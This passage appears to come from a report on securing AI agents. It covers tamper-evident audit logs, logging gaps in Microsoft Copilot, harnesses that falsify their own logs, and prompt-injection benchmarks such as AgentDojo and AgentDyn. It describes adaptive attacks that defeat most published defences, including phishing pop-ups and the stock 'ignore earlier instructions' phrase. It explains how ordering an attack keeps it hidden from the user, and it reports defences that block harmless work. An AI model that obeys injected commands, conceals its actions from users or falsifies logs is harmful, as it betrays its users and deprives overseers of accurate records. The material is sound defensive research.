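Plain logging detected nothing, and no version raised a false alarm. The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its code. The row for forks is the most important. Only the anchored root exposed forks, because each version of a forked history is consistent in itself, like the fully recalculated chain in Ana's example. These results mostly follow from the mathematics. They confirm that the prototype works as designed, but not that it would withstand a skilled intruder in a real company.

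Recording an event took 512 bytes and a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. A production system could do this in the background. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. With batches of that size and one event per second, an intruder could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of the record.

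Many companies do not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler when both sides already trust it. A blockchain is useful when two organizations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party. The researchers did not test these alternatives against their own system.

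### A draft format without official standing

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), by Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI, proposes a common format for such records, with hash-chaining and optional signatures. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The page for the first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual draft that is not in any of the IETF's publication streams. The draft's "Standards Track" label is the status Sharif hopes it will reach. The August revision will expire on February 19, 2027 unless a new one replaces it. It still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, although the EU had postponed them in July.

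Still, the revision usefully requires the harness to record a denial before the action would have run, since an entry written afterward does not prove that any check happened in time. If a component other than the agent wrote the record, the record must also name that component.

Another draft, AIMS, has more standing because it belongs to an IETF working group, but it too is unfinished and creates no legal duty. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, according to Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026).

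### Does a chain that verifies make the record true?

Companies may be tempted to argue that their chain verifies, so their record is true. This follows only if all of these premises hold:

- Nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them.
- The harness logged every action.
- Each entry was correct when the harness wrote it.
- Nobody forged the labels that state where data came from.
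- No attacker controlled the logger.

A verified chain with an outside checkpoint supports only the first premise. Any of the others can be false even when the chain verifies.

**Missing actions.** Zhao describes a fictional firm that says a person approves every external email. Its agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes verification. But the log lists three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

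Zhao proves that sealing a log cannot show whether the agent left something out of it. If an agent sends three approved emails in a month and logs them, its log is identical to one from a month in which it also sent an unapproved email and didn't log it. Any rule that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and a verdict that the firm kept its promise to send only approved emails would be wrong in the second. Showing that the firm broke its promise is easier, because one delivery by the agent without an approval is enough, as long as the record of approvals is complete.

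Microsoft 365 Copilot had a gap in its audit log in 2025. Zack Korman, the security researcher who reported it to Microsoft, describes it in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Copilot normally left an audit entry when it summarized a file, but if the user asked it not to link to the file, the log did not record the access. Korman noticed the problem by chance while testing another product, so users could have caused it accidentally. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for August 17, but told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap more narrowly, as an audit event that lacked the file's name, and found the name present after the fix. Either way, an investigator could not have learned from that log which file Copilot had opened. Another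 researcher, Michael Bargury, had pointed out the problem at a security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.

In late August 2025, researchers at Datadog found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, was not logging four kinds of administrative change. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) explains that someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off the logging of its conversations without leaving an audit record of either change. Microsoft reproduced the problem and fixed it by October. Datadog's tests later found that logging had become unreliable again for two of the four kinds of change, though Microsoft said in March 2026 that it could not replicate this.

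An attacker can also cause gaps. Besides unlogged channels and flooding, Shah and Kathrotia warn of attacks that overflow the log's buffer, causing the harness to skip records. The Flight Recorder has the same weakness, because it can detect a missing batch but not an event that never reached it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness itself falsifies the log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, then modified aider to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

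A harness's record can mislead even if no one has tampered with the harness. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, the records of 19 of 28 runs were missing some of the tool calls the model had requested, for this or a similar reason.

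A web page may contain a planted line that falsely states where its text came from. If the harness copies that line into the audit trail, the hash chain will preserve the false label just as it would a true one. Linking each result to its tool call prevents this, but the link establishes only which tool returned the text, and the tool may have been wrong about who wrote it.

An intruder who controls the logging software can write false entries that are correctly chained, signed and anchored. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore promise to protect only entries recorded before the break-in. They suggest running the gateway for tool calls on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass or replace, but they have not built this setup.

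### A second record outside the harness

Dai and colleagues found the missing and false entries by comparing the harness's record with a ledger they built for their tests. A separate process logged every message between the harness and the model, every program started and every file changed. Anything found only in this ledger was an omission from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record was an invention or an alteration.

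The comparison exposed all 28 falsified aider logs. In a stricter test, the researchers finalized their rules before collecting records from 84 runs with a new model. They detected 64 of 66 alterations. They raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though in 15 of them they found tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

Careful reading was not a reliable way to detect altered records. In an earlier set of runs, one model identified 49 percent of altered records and wrongly flagged 5 percent of unaltered ones. Another identified 85 percent but also flagged 42 percent of unaltered records. Human readers identified 37 percent of altered records by majority vote.

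A ledger of messages to the model can fail to reveal a false record if the harness sent the model the same false information. In 14 runs, the researchers altered the harness to report failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its record. The message ledger contained the same false result. The log of programs recorded how each test had actually ended, and it revealed the false reports in all 11 runs where a test failed.

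The ledger still relies on an honest operator, because the operator could rewrite it. As a check, the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger. They tested only short coding tasks. For an assistant that handles email, a mail gateway run by another team could provide similar independent records, as long as the assistant has no other way to send mail.

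Few AI assistants keep a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that did.

### Full records and privacy

A second record also creates another copy of people's data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the whole task, the model's reasoning and retrieved personal data, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that if records show Copilot opened certain files, the opposing party in a lawsuit might demand those files. Yet an auditor needs the text of an email to judge whether it disclosed confidential information.

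One remedy is to store hashes instead of text. Sharif's draft prohibits raw inputs and outputs in audit records and includes only a hash of each tool call's arguments. An auditor who has obtained an email elsewhere can confirm that the assistant sent it, but cannot read the recipient's address from the record. The draft therefore lets operators keep the original data in a separate system with restricted access.

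A plain hash can also reveal what it is meant to hide, because someone who suspects that a record refers to a certain email address can hash that address and compare the codes. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an outsider cannot test guesses. Shah and Kathrotia recommend using keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and keeping the full text in encrypted or restricted storage.

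Encryption also lets a company disclose some events without revealing the rest. The Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. But the recorder derives these keys from a single key for the whole batch, and a court that obtained the batch key could read every event in the batch.

Deleting a record outright breaks a hash chain, so a log with limited retention needs another way to remove old content. In aiAuthZ, the hashes cover a code for the content rather than the encrypted content itself, so the chain still verifies after the system erases the content at the end of the retention period. The system keeps the rest of the entry and adds a new entry noting the erasure. Sharif's draft replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" containing the original record's hash. The tombstone shows that someone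 deleted the record, but an auditor has to trust the stated reason.

A company can also erase data by destroying the key. In the Flight Recorder, the company must destroy or replace the batch key, because anyone who holds it can recreate the keys to individual events. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this satisfies European data protection law, partly because the remaining details may still identify a person.

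Erasure also limits later investigations, such as tracing a planted memory to its source. Ana's company could still prove that its harness refused an email on May 4, but not what the email contained. Sharif recommends keeping records for at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others.

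## Testing the defences against attack

An audit trail can show afterwards whether an assistant obeyed an embedded command. To find out beforehand, researchers attack assistants in simulated offices and banks and count how often the attacks succeed. Many of the attack success rates in earlier sections come from AgentDojo, a benchmark. Benchmarks are shared sets of tasks with a scoring method, which let researchers compare designs.

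### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built four simulated environments for *AgentDojo* (2024): a bank, a travel agency, the messaging application Slack, and a workspace with email, a calendar and cloud storage. Each contains invented data, and tools that read and change that data, so an event the assistant creates is there the next time it reads the calendar. Some items, such as an email or a web page, have a placeholder for an attacker's text.

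A single test runs as follows:

1. The assistant receives a user task, such as paying the bill in a certain file.
2. The test software picks an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. It words the goal in the style of the attack under test and inserts it in something the assistant will read during the user's task.
3. The assistant works until it gives a final answer.
4. Two short programs inspect the answer and the final state of the environment. One checks whether the assistant completed the user's task, and the other whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

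Debenedetti and colleagues wrote a check for every task. Having a language model judge the results would have taken less work, but an injection that deceives the assistant might also deceive the judge.

The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. The first version had these numbers:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
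| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A later version has more attacker's goals for the workspace, which brings the total to the 949 pairs in AgentSentry's tests.

AgentDojo produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the assistant completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of user and attacker tasks in which the assistant completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. The third score is the attack success rate.

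### From InjecAgent to the benchmarks of 2026

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) appeared three months before AgentDojo and is much simpler. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker's instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each test starts after the assistant has called the right tool. The testers supply a prepared result containing the attacker's instruction and check what the assistant does next. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews contains an instruction to book an appointment. GPT-4 followed the attacker's instruction in 24 percent of cases, and in 47 percent when the testers added a stock phrase telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. Those figures are now out of date. The method also shows little about whether an assistant can finish a longer job while under attack, which AgentDojo later tested.

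AgentDojo is still widely used, but it has become too easy in some respects. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the assistant to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues' percentages imply about 20 data-dependent tasks, probably because Li and colleagues count paying a bill from a file as predictable, since the assistant always reads the file and then pays. AgentDojo's outside content also rarely contains an instruction the assistant ought to follow. A defence can therefore score well by making the assistant keep to its first plan and ignore every instruction in outside content.

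AgentDyn's 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life. All require replanning, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. AgentDyn is stricter about where an attacker can write. In one AgentDojo task, the attack is in the main text of a website whose owner is honest. AgentDyn moves it to an advertising banner on the same site, because outsiders can buy that space.

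Researchers now often use both benchmarks, as *StepGuard* (2026) does. Among new approaches, *MetaPI* (November 2026) turns ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of prompt injection, and *On Task, Off Track* (October 2026) concentrates on injections whose goal is close to what the user asked for. Such injections are likely to be hard to catch for any defence that looks for actions unrelated to the user's request.

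### How scoring can mislead

Of Costa and colleagues' corrections to AgentDojo's scores for FIDES, only those for blocked tool calls clearly fix scoring errors. For example, one goal in Slack is to get an outsider invited. AgentDojo checks only whether the invitation tool was called, so it reported success even when the call was blocked and nobody was invited.

The other corrections depend on what counts as harm. A user who books a trip because of planted praise might well call that a successful attack. Costa and colleagues applied the same corrections to the undefended planner, so they did not favour their own system. But they designed the defence and decided which failures to excuse, so it helps that they published the counts with and without the corrections.

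Errors can also make an assistant look safer than it is. One travel goal requires the assistant to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o often did one of the two. The check requires both, so the attack's recorded success rate was zero, even though emailing the details alone would harm the user.

Sometimes an assistant fails to carry out an attacker's instructions only because it can't. When Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 draft such instructions, about 30 percent lacked a necessary detail, such as the currency in which to sell some Bitcoin. An assistant that stopped to ask for the currency would have appeared to resist the attack, so the researchers added the missing details by hand. AgentDojo checks for this problem by also giving the assistant each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to see whether the assistant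 can achieve it, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

A defence can reduce successful attacks by disabling the assistant. In Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, a classifier from the company ProtectAI reduced the attack success rate from 37.8 to 0.9 percent. But the assistant completed none of the 60 user tasks, even without an attack, because the classifier removed the instructions it needed.

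A low attack success rate can also be due to the model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 percent of cases without any defence, so any defence added to that model would look almost perfect. Li and colleagues concentrated on older models because they think many newer ones have already been exposed to the standard attack in training. If so, a good score may partly measure familiarity with that attack's wording.

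### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses the same text against every defence, while an adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the defence or feedback from failed attempts. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark paper, warned that it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, and its benchmark lets others add new ones. Many researchers still used the standard attack.

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Two mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules, and most of the others address prompt injection. The researchers attacked the defences with several kinds of automated search and a public contest that drew more than 500 people. They got past most of the twelve more than 90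 percent of the time, although most of the original reports had given attack success rates near zero.

Spotlighting marks outside text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request. These defences let through as few as 1 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95 percent of adaptive ones. MELON reruns the model without the user's request. An automated search for attacks succeeded against it 76 percent of the time without knowing how the defence worked, and 95 percent of the time with that knowledge. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

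Nasr and colleagues tested the defences against strong attackers. They allowed large amounts of computing because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Against the classifiers, the search also received the classifier's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see. The twelve defences all relied on prompts, training, classifiers or a secret test. None was a fixed policy check on tool calls, so the results do not apply directly to designs like FIDES.

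*AutoDojo* uses a cheaper and weaker attacker. Its software has a language model rewrite an attack over six rounds. The model's only feedback is the number of cases in which each version worked, and it isn't told which defence is in use. Ma and colleagues ran the software against ten defences. The table gives attack success rates for four of them on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model.

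| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, a model that removes injections from text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI, a classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT, a plan made in advance plus a model that reviews departures from it | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A defence's score means little without a description of the attacker. The PIGuard classifier let through no attacks when the attack was fixed, 28 percent after six rounds of rewriting, and 71 percent against Nasr and colleagues' search, although the assistants' models also differed between these tests. Results for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore embedded commands, also varied with the attack. Fixed attacks succeeded 1.9 percent of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0 percent on AgentDyn, while an adaptive search on AgentDojo succeeded 96 percent of the time.

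An attack's success also depends on what the user asked for. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address with the new address included. Others, such as a request to pay a bill, specify the action but leave details to a file. The most open ones leave even the choice of action to outside content, as when a user asks the assistant to do everything on an online to-do list. An attacker who can add an item to that list doesn't need to write anything that looks like an attack. Adaptive attacks got past PIGuard on 17.3 percent of the fully specified tasks and 54.2 percent of the most open ones.

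This pattern did not appear with Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, which accepts a sensitive argument only if its value can be traced to the user. The attack success rate stayed at or below 11 percent in every group, because these systems usually did not permit the action the attacker wanted, however the attacker phrased the request.

### Pop-ups aimed at web assistants

Assistants that operate websites act on what they see on the screen, so an attacker can put a command in a pop-up. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., November 2026) compared defences against such attacks on harmless imitations of ten well-known websites. The pop-ups looked routine. One, for example, said that the user's session had expired and offered a sign-in button. The button opened a page the attacker controlled or started a download. Its destination was in the page's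 code and not on the screen, so a defence that examined only a screenshot could not detect it.

The researchers tested two kinds of assistant. A browser-use assistant receives a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, while a computer-use assistant receives only the screenshot and clicks on positions in it. They tested 11 defence configurations on the first kind and 10 on the second. The defences included classifiers that inspect the page, a guard that compares each action with the user's task, and prompts with added warnings or examples. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could try at most ten versions of each page, including the original. An attack succeeded only if the assistant typed something into the false sign-in page, granted a permission or requested the file before the defence raised an alarm.

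Adaptive attacks succeeded 92.0 percent of the time on average against browser-use assistants and 91.9 percent against computer-use assistants. But most of these defences hardly worked to begin with. The original pop-ups already succeeded about 81 and 78 percent of the time on average, compared with 89 and 92 percent when there was no defence. Adaptation made the largest difference against the few defences that had stopped something:

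| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which analyzes screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense, which shows the assistant examples of caution | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B, a classifier | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

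SnapGuard did well at first largely by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which the plain borders of the test pages set off. The attacker could avoid these alarms by changing the page's appearance. DeAction held up best with the browser-use assistant because it often refused to grant permissions unrelated to the user's task.

The same small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, powered both assistants and rewrote the attacks. A stronger model might be harder to deceive, and a stronger attacker might write better pop-ups, so the figures may not hold for leading commercial assistants. The comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks is more informative. Several defences had stopped nearly all the pop-ups from an older benchmark, VPI-Bench, which left the malicious request in plain view.

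### What repeated attempts add

If an attack works 1 percent of the time and attempts are independent, the formula applied to GPT-6 Astra's failure rate gives the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 percent.

Real attempts are not independent, as Anthropic's desktop results showed, and one reason is that tasks differ. Imagine 100 tasks, with an attack that always works on one of them and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 1 percent. But an attacker who picks one task at random and tries 100 times has a 1 percent chance of success, not 63. More generally, if the success probability *p* varies between tasks and E stands for the average over tasks, then

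1 − E[(1 − *p*)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[*p*])ⁿ.

The simple formula thus gives the highest possible figure for an attacker who repeats the same attack on one randomly chosen task. An attacker who can try all 100 tasks will find the weak one. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, therefore recommends examining results task by task as well as on average, and testing each attack more than once.

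An attacker who finds out why one attempt failed can improve the next, as the results for PIGuard and SnapGuard show, so the chance of success rises with each round. A company may not see the failed attempts, since an attacker can often practice on a personal account with the same product. The attacker may not even need to practice on that product. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took pages that had deceived their own assistants and tried them, unchanged, on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The pages still succeeded between 84 and 95 percent of the time on average.

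Many people's assistants use the same model with the same defence, so an attack that works on one is more likely to work on others. If an attacker sent the same email to 10,000 people and each assistant had a separate 1 percent chance of obeying the command hidden in it, about 100 would obey. When assistants share a model and defence, the email may instead fail nearly everywhere or work on thousands of them at once.

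### Independent comparisons of current models

Public contests come closest to a test by real attackers. Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. Participants tried to make an assistant carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed some of the time.

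*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) explains that the contest's organizers showed each participant the models under random false names, so that nobody could single out a model with a reputation for weakness. The organizers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, to be fair to those that lack it. Many people use these models with reasoning on, and the contest does not show whether it would have helped the models resist the attacks.

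The 13 models came from families such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the developer Reflection, describes further rounds of the contest up to August 2026. A three-week contest with large prizes now tests complete commercial assistants, including the harness. That should be more useful to buyers than a test of the model alone, because a harness can block a model's mistakes.

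Academic comparisons are even more out of date. In AgentDyn's tests with a fixed attack and no added defence, the attack succeeded 37.8 percent of the time against GPT-4o, 20.6 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.9 percent against both Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The equal rates for Claude and Llama are misleading, because Claude completed 60 percent of the user tasks when there was no attack and Llama completed only 10 percent. Llama may often have failed to carry out the attacker's commands for the same reason it failed to complete the user tasks.

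OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, after the August round. Anyone choosing an assistant therefore still depends heavily on developers' own reports about the newest models.

### Would the user notice?

An attack success rate does not distinguish an attack that the user discovers at once from one that stays hidden for months. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, a study from August 2026, divide successful attacks by what the assistant's final answer reveals. An overt success leaves some sign of the attacker's action in the answer, and a covert success leaves none. Every success is one or the other, so

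attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate.

In the Project X example, suppose the assistant sends Ben's report to Eve and then sends the summary to Mia. If it tells Ana only that Mia has the summary, Eve's attack is covert. If it adds that it forwarded an email as requested, Ana can ask who requested it.

Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks on four models in AgentDojo and found that the order of events made a large difference to whether an attack stayed hidden. In 68 percent of the covert cases, the assistant had returned to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's action. In 71 percent of the overt cases, it had stopped right after that action. The likely reason is that the final answer tends to describe whatever the assistant did last. The researchers then designed an attack meant to stay hidden. Its covert success rate was 4 to 12 percentage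 points higher than that of the best earlier attack on each of the four models.

No users took part in the study. A language model judged whether each final answer revealed the attack, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of a second model and with human labels. The overt rate therefore measures how often the answer revealed the attack, which may differ from how often users would notice it. A busy person may skip the sentence that mentions a forwarded email, but may later find a covert payment on a bank statement.

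Because the model's answer can hide an attack, the harness could add its own list of sent messages and payments below it.

### What a score of zero establishes

When no attack succeeds in a test of a trained model or a classifier, as in AgentSentry's 949 cases, the result limits the failure rate only for attacks like those tested. The attack used against PIGuard never succeeded until *AutoDojo* rewrote it. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can never prove such a defence robust, and that the best a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail. A result of zero is stronger evidence when the testers were skilled, had time and money, and knew the full design.

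Some defences reduce an attack's success rate to zero because they were trained on the attacks used to test them. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained the WARD-2B classifier on their own attack pages, and the success rate of the original pop-ups fell from about 90 percent to zero. But the retrained classifier also flagged 77 percent of harmless pop-ups with the browser-use assistant and 39 percent with the computer-use assistant. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general rather than to recognize malicious ones.

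Zero successful attacks means something different when the defence is a fixed policy check. FIDES ignores the wording of an email when it blocks a payment, so the block also covers emails that nobody has written yet. That assurance comes from the rule and the code that enforces it. The benchmark tests that code. A single forbidden payment that went through would reveal a bug or a way around the check, and zero successes means that the testers found neither.

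Some systems combine code with a language model's judgement. In Progent, code enforces the rules but a language model drafts them, and adaptive attacks succeeded in 7.7 percent of *AutoDojo*'s cases with GPT-4o-mini. DRIFT also relies on a model for some decisions, and its failure rate more than doubled when the attack adapted. Ma and colleagues found that attackers generally gain more from adapting when a model makes part of the decision during the run. They argue that systems that track where data came from are immune to reworded attacks, provided their policies are correct.

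The AgentDojo tests of FIDES assumed correct labels, so the benchmark is least useful for checking that condition. Someone trying to defeat FIDES in a real company would gain little by rewriting Eve's email, and would do better to look for a mailbox or folder that the company has labeled as trusted by mistake, or for a harmful action that its policies allow.

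## What the defences cost in capability, time and attention

FIDES, with its policy checks on, stopped every forbidden action in AgentDojo, but it also completed far fewer of the users' tasks than an assistant with no defence. A defence can cost its user something in four ways:

- Its rules forbid what the task requires. If no payment may follow from an untrusted file, the assistant can't pay a bill as the file directs, however good its model is.
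- The model makes more mistakes because the design is harder to use. It may mix up the names of variables, for example.
- A check refuses something harmless, such as a website's instruction to log in first.
- The assistant takes longer, uses more computing or interrupts a person for approval.

### FIDES with and without its checks

In 2025 Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks their planners completed when nobody was attacking. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, averaged over five runs.

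| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped the basic planner from completing more than half of the banking tasks and nearly four fifths of the Slack tasks it had completed without them, because a single untrusted message in its history blocked most consequential actions. FIDES hides such messages from its planner, and the checks reduced its task completion much less. With checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50 percent of tasks across the four suites, compared with 42 percent for the basic planner.

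Travel is the exception. Many of its tasks need only tools that the policies allow after the assistant has read untrusted text, as long as no confidential data leaks. None leaked, so the checks did not reduce the basic planner's performance there. FIDES still had to use variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly.

Most of FIDES's failures were on tasks that its policy is meant to block. Costa and colleagues traced the rest to mistakes by the model. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the planner fetched the list of all channels anyway and brought untrusted data into its history. In another, the user wanted a password reset link from the mailbox, and the planner could not tell the genuine sender from an untrusted one.

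Utility scores count lucky guesses as completed tasks. A simpler version of the planner, which could never read the contents of a variable, recommended the right hotel without access to any ratings. It also worked out the price of a New Year's gift because only one payment was dated January 1.

The gap between FIDES and the basic planner narrows when attackers are active. Attacks lowered the basic planner's average without checks from 84 to 72 percent, while FIDES with checks stayed at 50 percent.

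### Counting the approvals an assistant needs

FIDES's planner does not know which rules the harness will apply, so it can break them by accident. In February 2026 Kolluri and colleagues presented Prudentia, the extension of FIDES that can ask the user to endorse a hidden text. It also gives the planner the information it was missing:

1. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the planner knows the label of its own history.
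2. Before the planner reads a hidden text, it has to call a planning tool and explain why it needs the text and which tool calls will follow.
3. If a consequential action will follow, the planner can ask the user to endorse the text. If it only needs to show the user some information, it can read the text without asking.

In one recorded run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and the password reset link that FIDES had failed to retrieve. Neither request needed a consequential action, so the planner read the calendar entries without asking the user. It then took the link from an email sent from the company's own address rather than one from an AOL address, again without asking.

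The researchers argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to designs like FIDES because they assumed that an undefended assistant acts without supervision. Many real products ask a person before each consequential action. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, runs read-only tools without asking but requests approval for the others. A policy check can make most of these requests unnecessary, but a utility score does not measure this benefit.

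They therefore count approvals. Let *v*(*τ*) be the number of tool calls in a run *τ* that fail the policy check and need a person's approval. The approval load is the sum of *v*(*τ*) over all completed tasks. A second measure, the task completion rate at *k*, is

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(*τ*) ≤ *k*) / (number of tasks).

This is the share of tasks the assistant completes by itself when *k* = 0, and the ordinary utility score when *k* has no limit. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, the strongest model in the study.

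| Planner | Completed, unlimited approvals | Approval load | Completed, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic, asks only when a check fails | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Without human help, Prudentia completed about as many tasks as the basic planner did when a person answered every question. But the advantage depended on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 versus 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without any approvals (42.5 percent versus 50.3 percent).

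Kolluri and colleagues also tried Prudentia on WASP, a test for web assistants on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites. Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded. With most models it also completed more tasks than the basic planner, which the injected text often confused. But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the planner to read what strangers have written.

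No people took part in either test. The researchers assumed a user who approves every legitimate request and stops every malicious one.

### Harmless instructions that defences block

AgentDyn, whose tasks all include helpful instructions from third parties, shows how much work is lost when defences refuse something harmless. In one scenario, a bank emails a one-time password when a transfer exceeds $500, and the assistant has to fetch the password to finish the payment. Nothing in the user's request indicates that the assistant will need the mailbox.

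Li and colleagues tested ten defences on the 60 tasks. For six of these defences, the table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack and the success rate of a fixed attack.

| Defence | Completed, GPT-4o | Completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 71.7% | 37.8% | 0.9% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 68.3% | 27.6% | 0.4% |
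| PromptGuard 2, a classifier | 60.0% | 70.0% | 27.2% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard, a classifier | 10.0% | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tool Filter, which discards tools at the start | 8.3% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 16.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 28.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

With GPT-4o, the defences that stopped most attacks also kept the assistant from doing most of its work. PIGuard mistook helpful instructions for attacks. Tool Filter discarded tools, such as the mailbox in the bank example, before it was clear that the assistant would need them. DRIFT relied too heavily on its first plan. Progent's model had trouble choosing permissions when there were many tools, and its errors accumulated until the harness blocked almost everything useful.

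PromptGuard 2 seems to have no drawbacks until an attack arrives. It then discards the whole tool result, including the part the user needs. GPT-4o's utility under attack fell to 20.8 percent with this defence.

Training did not have this effect. Meta SecAlign, the trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, completed 55 percent of the tasks, compared with 10 percent for the original model. However, Meta SecAlign is still easy to defeat with an adaptive attack.

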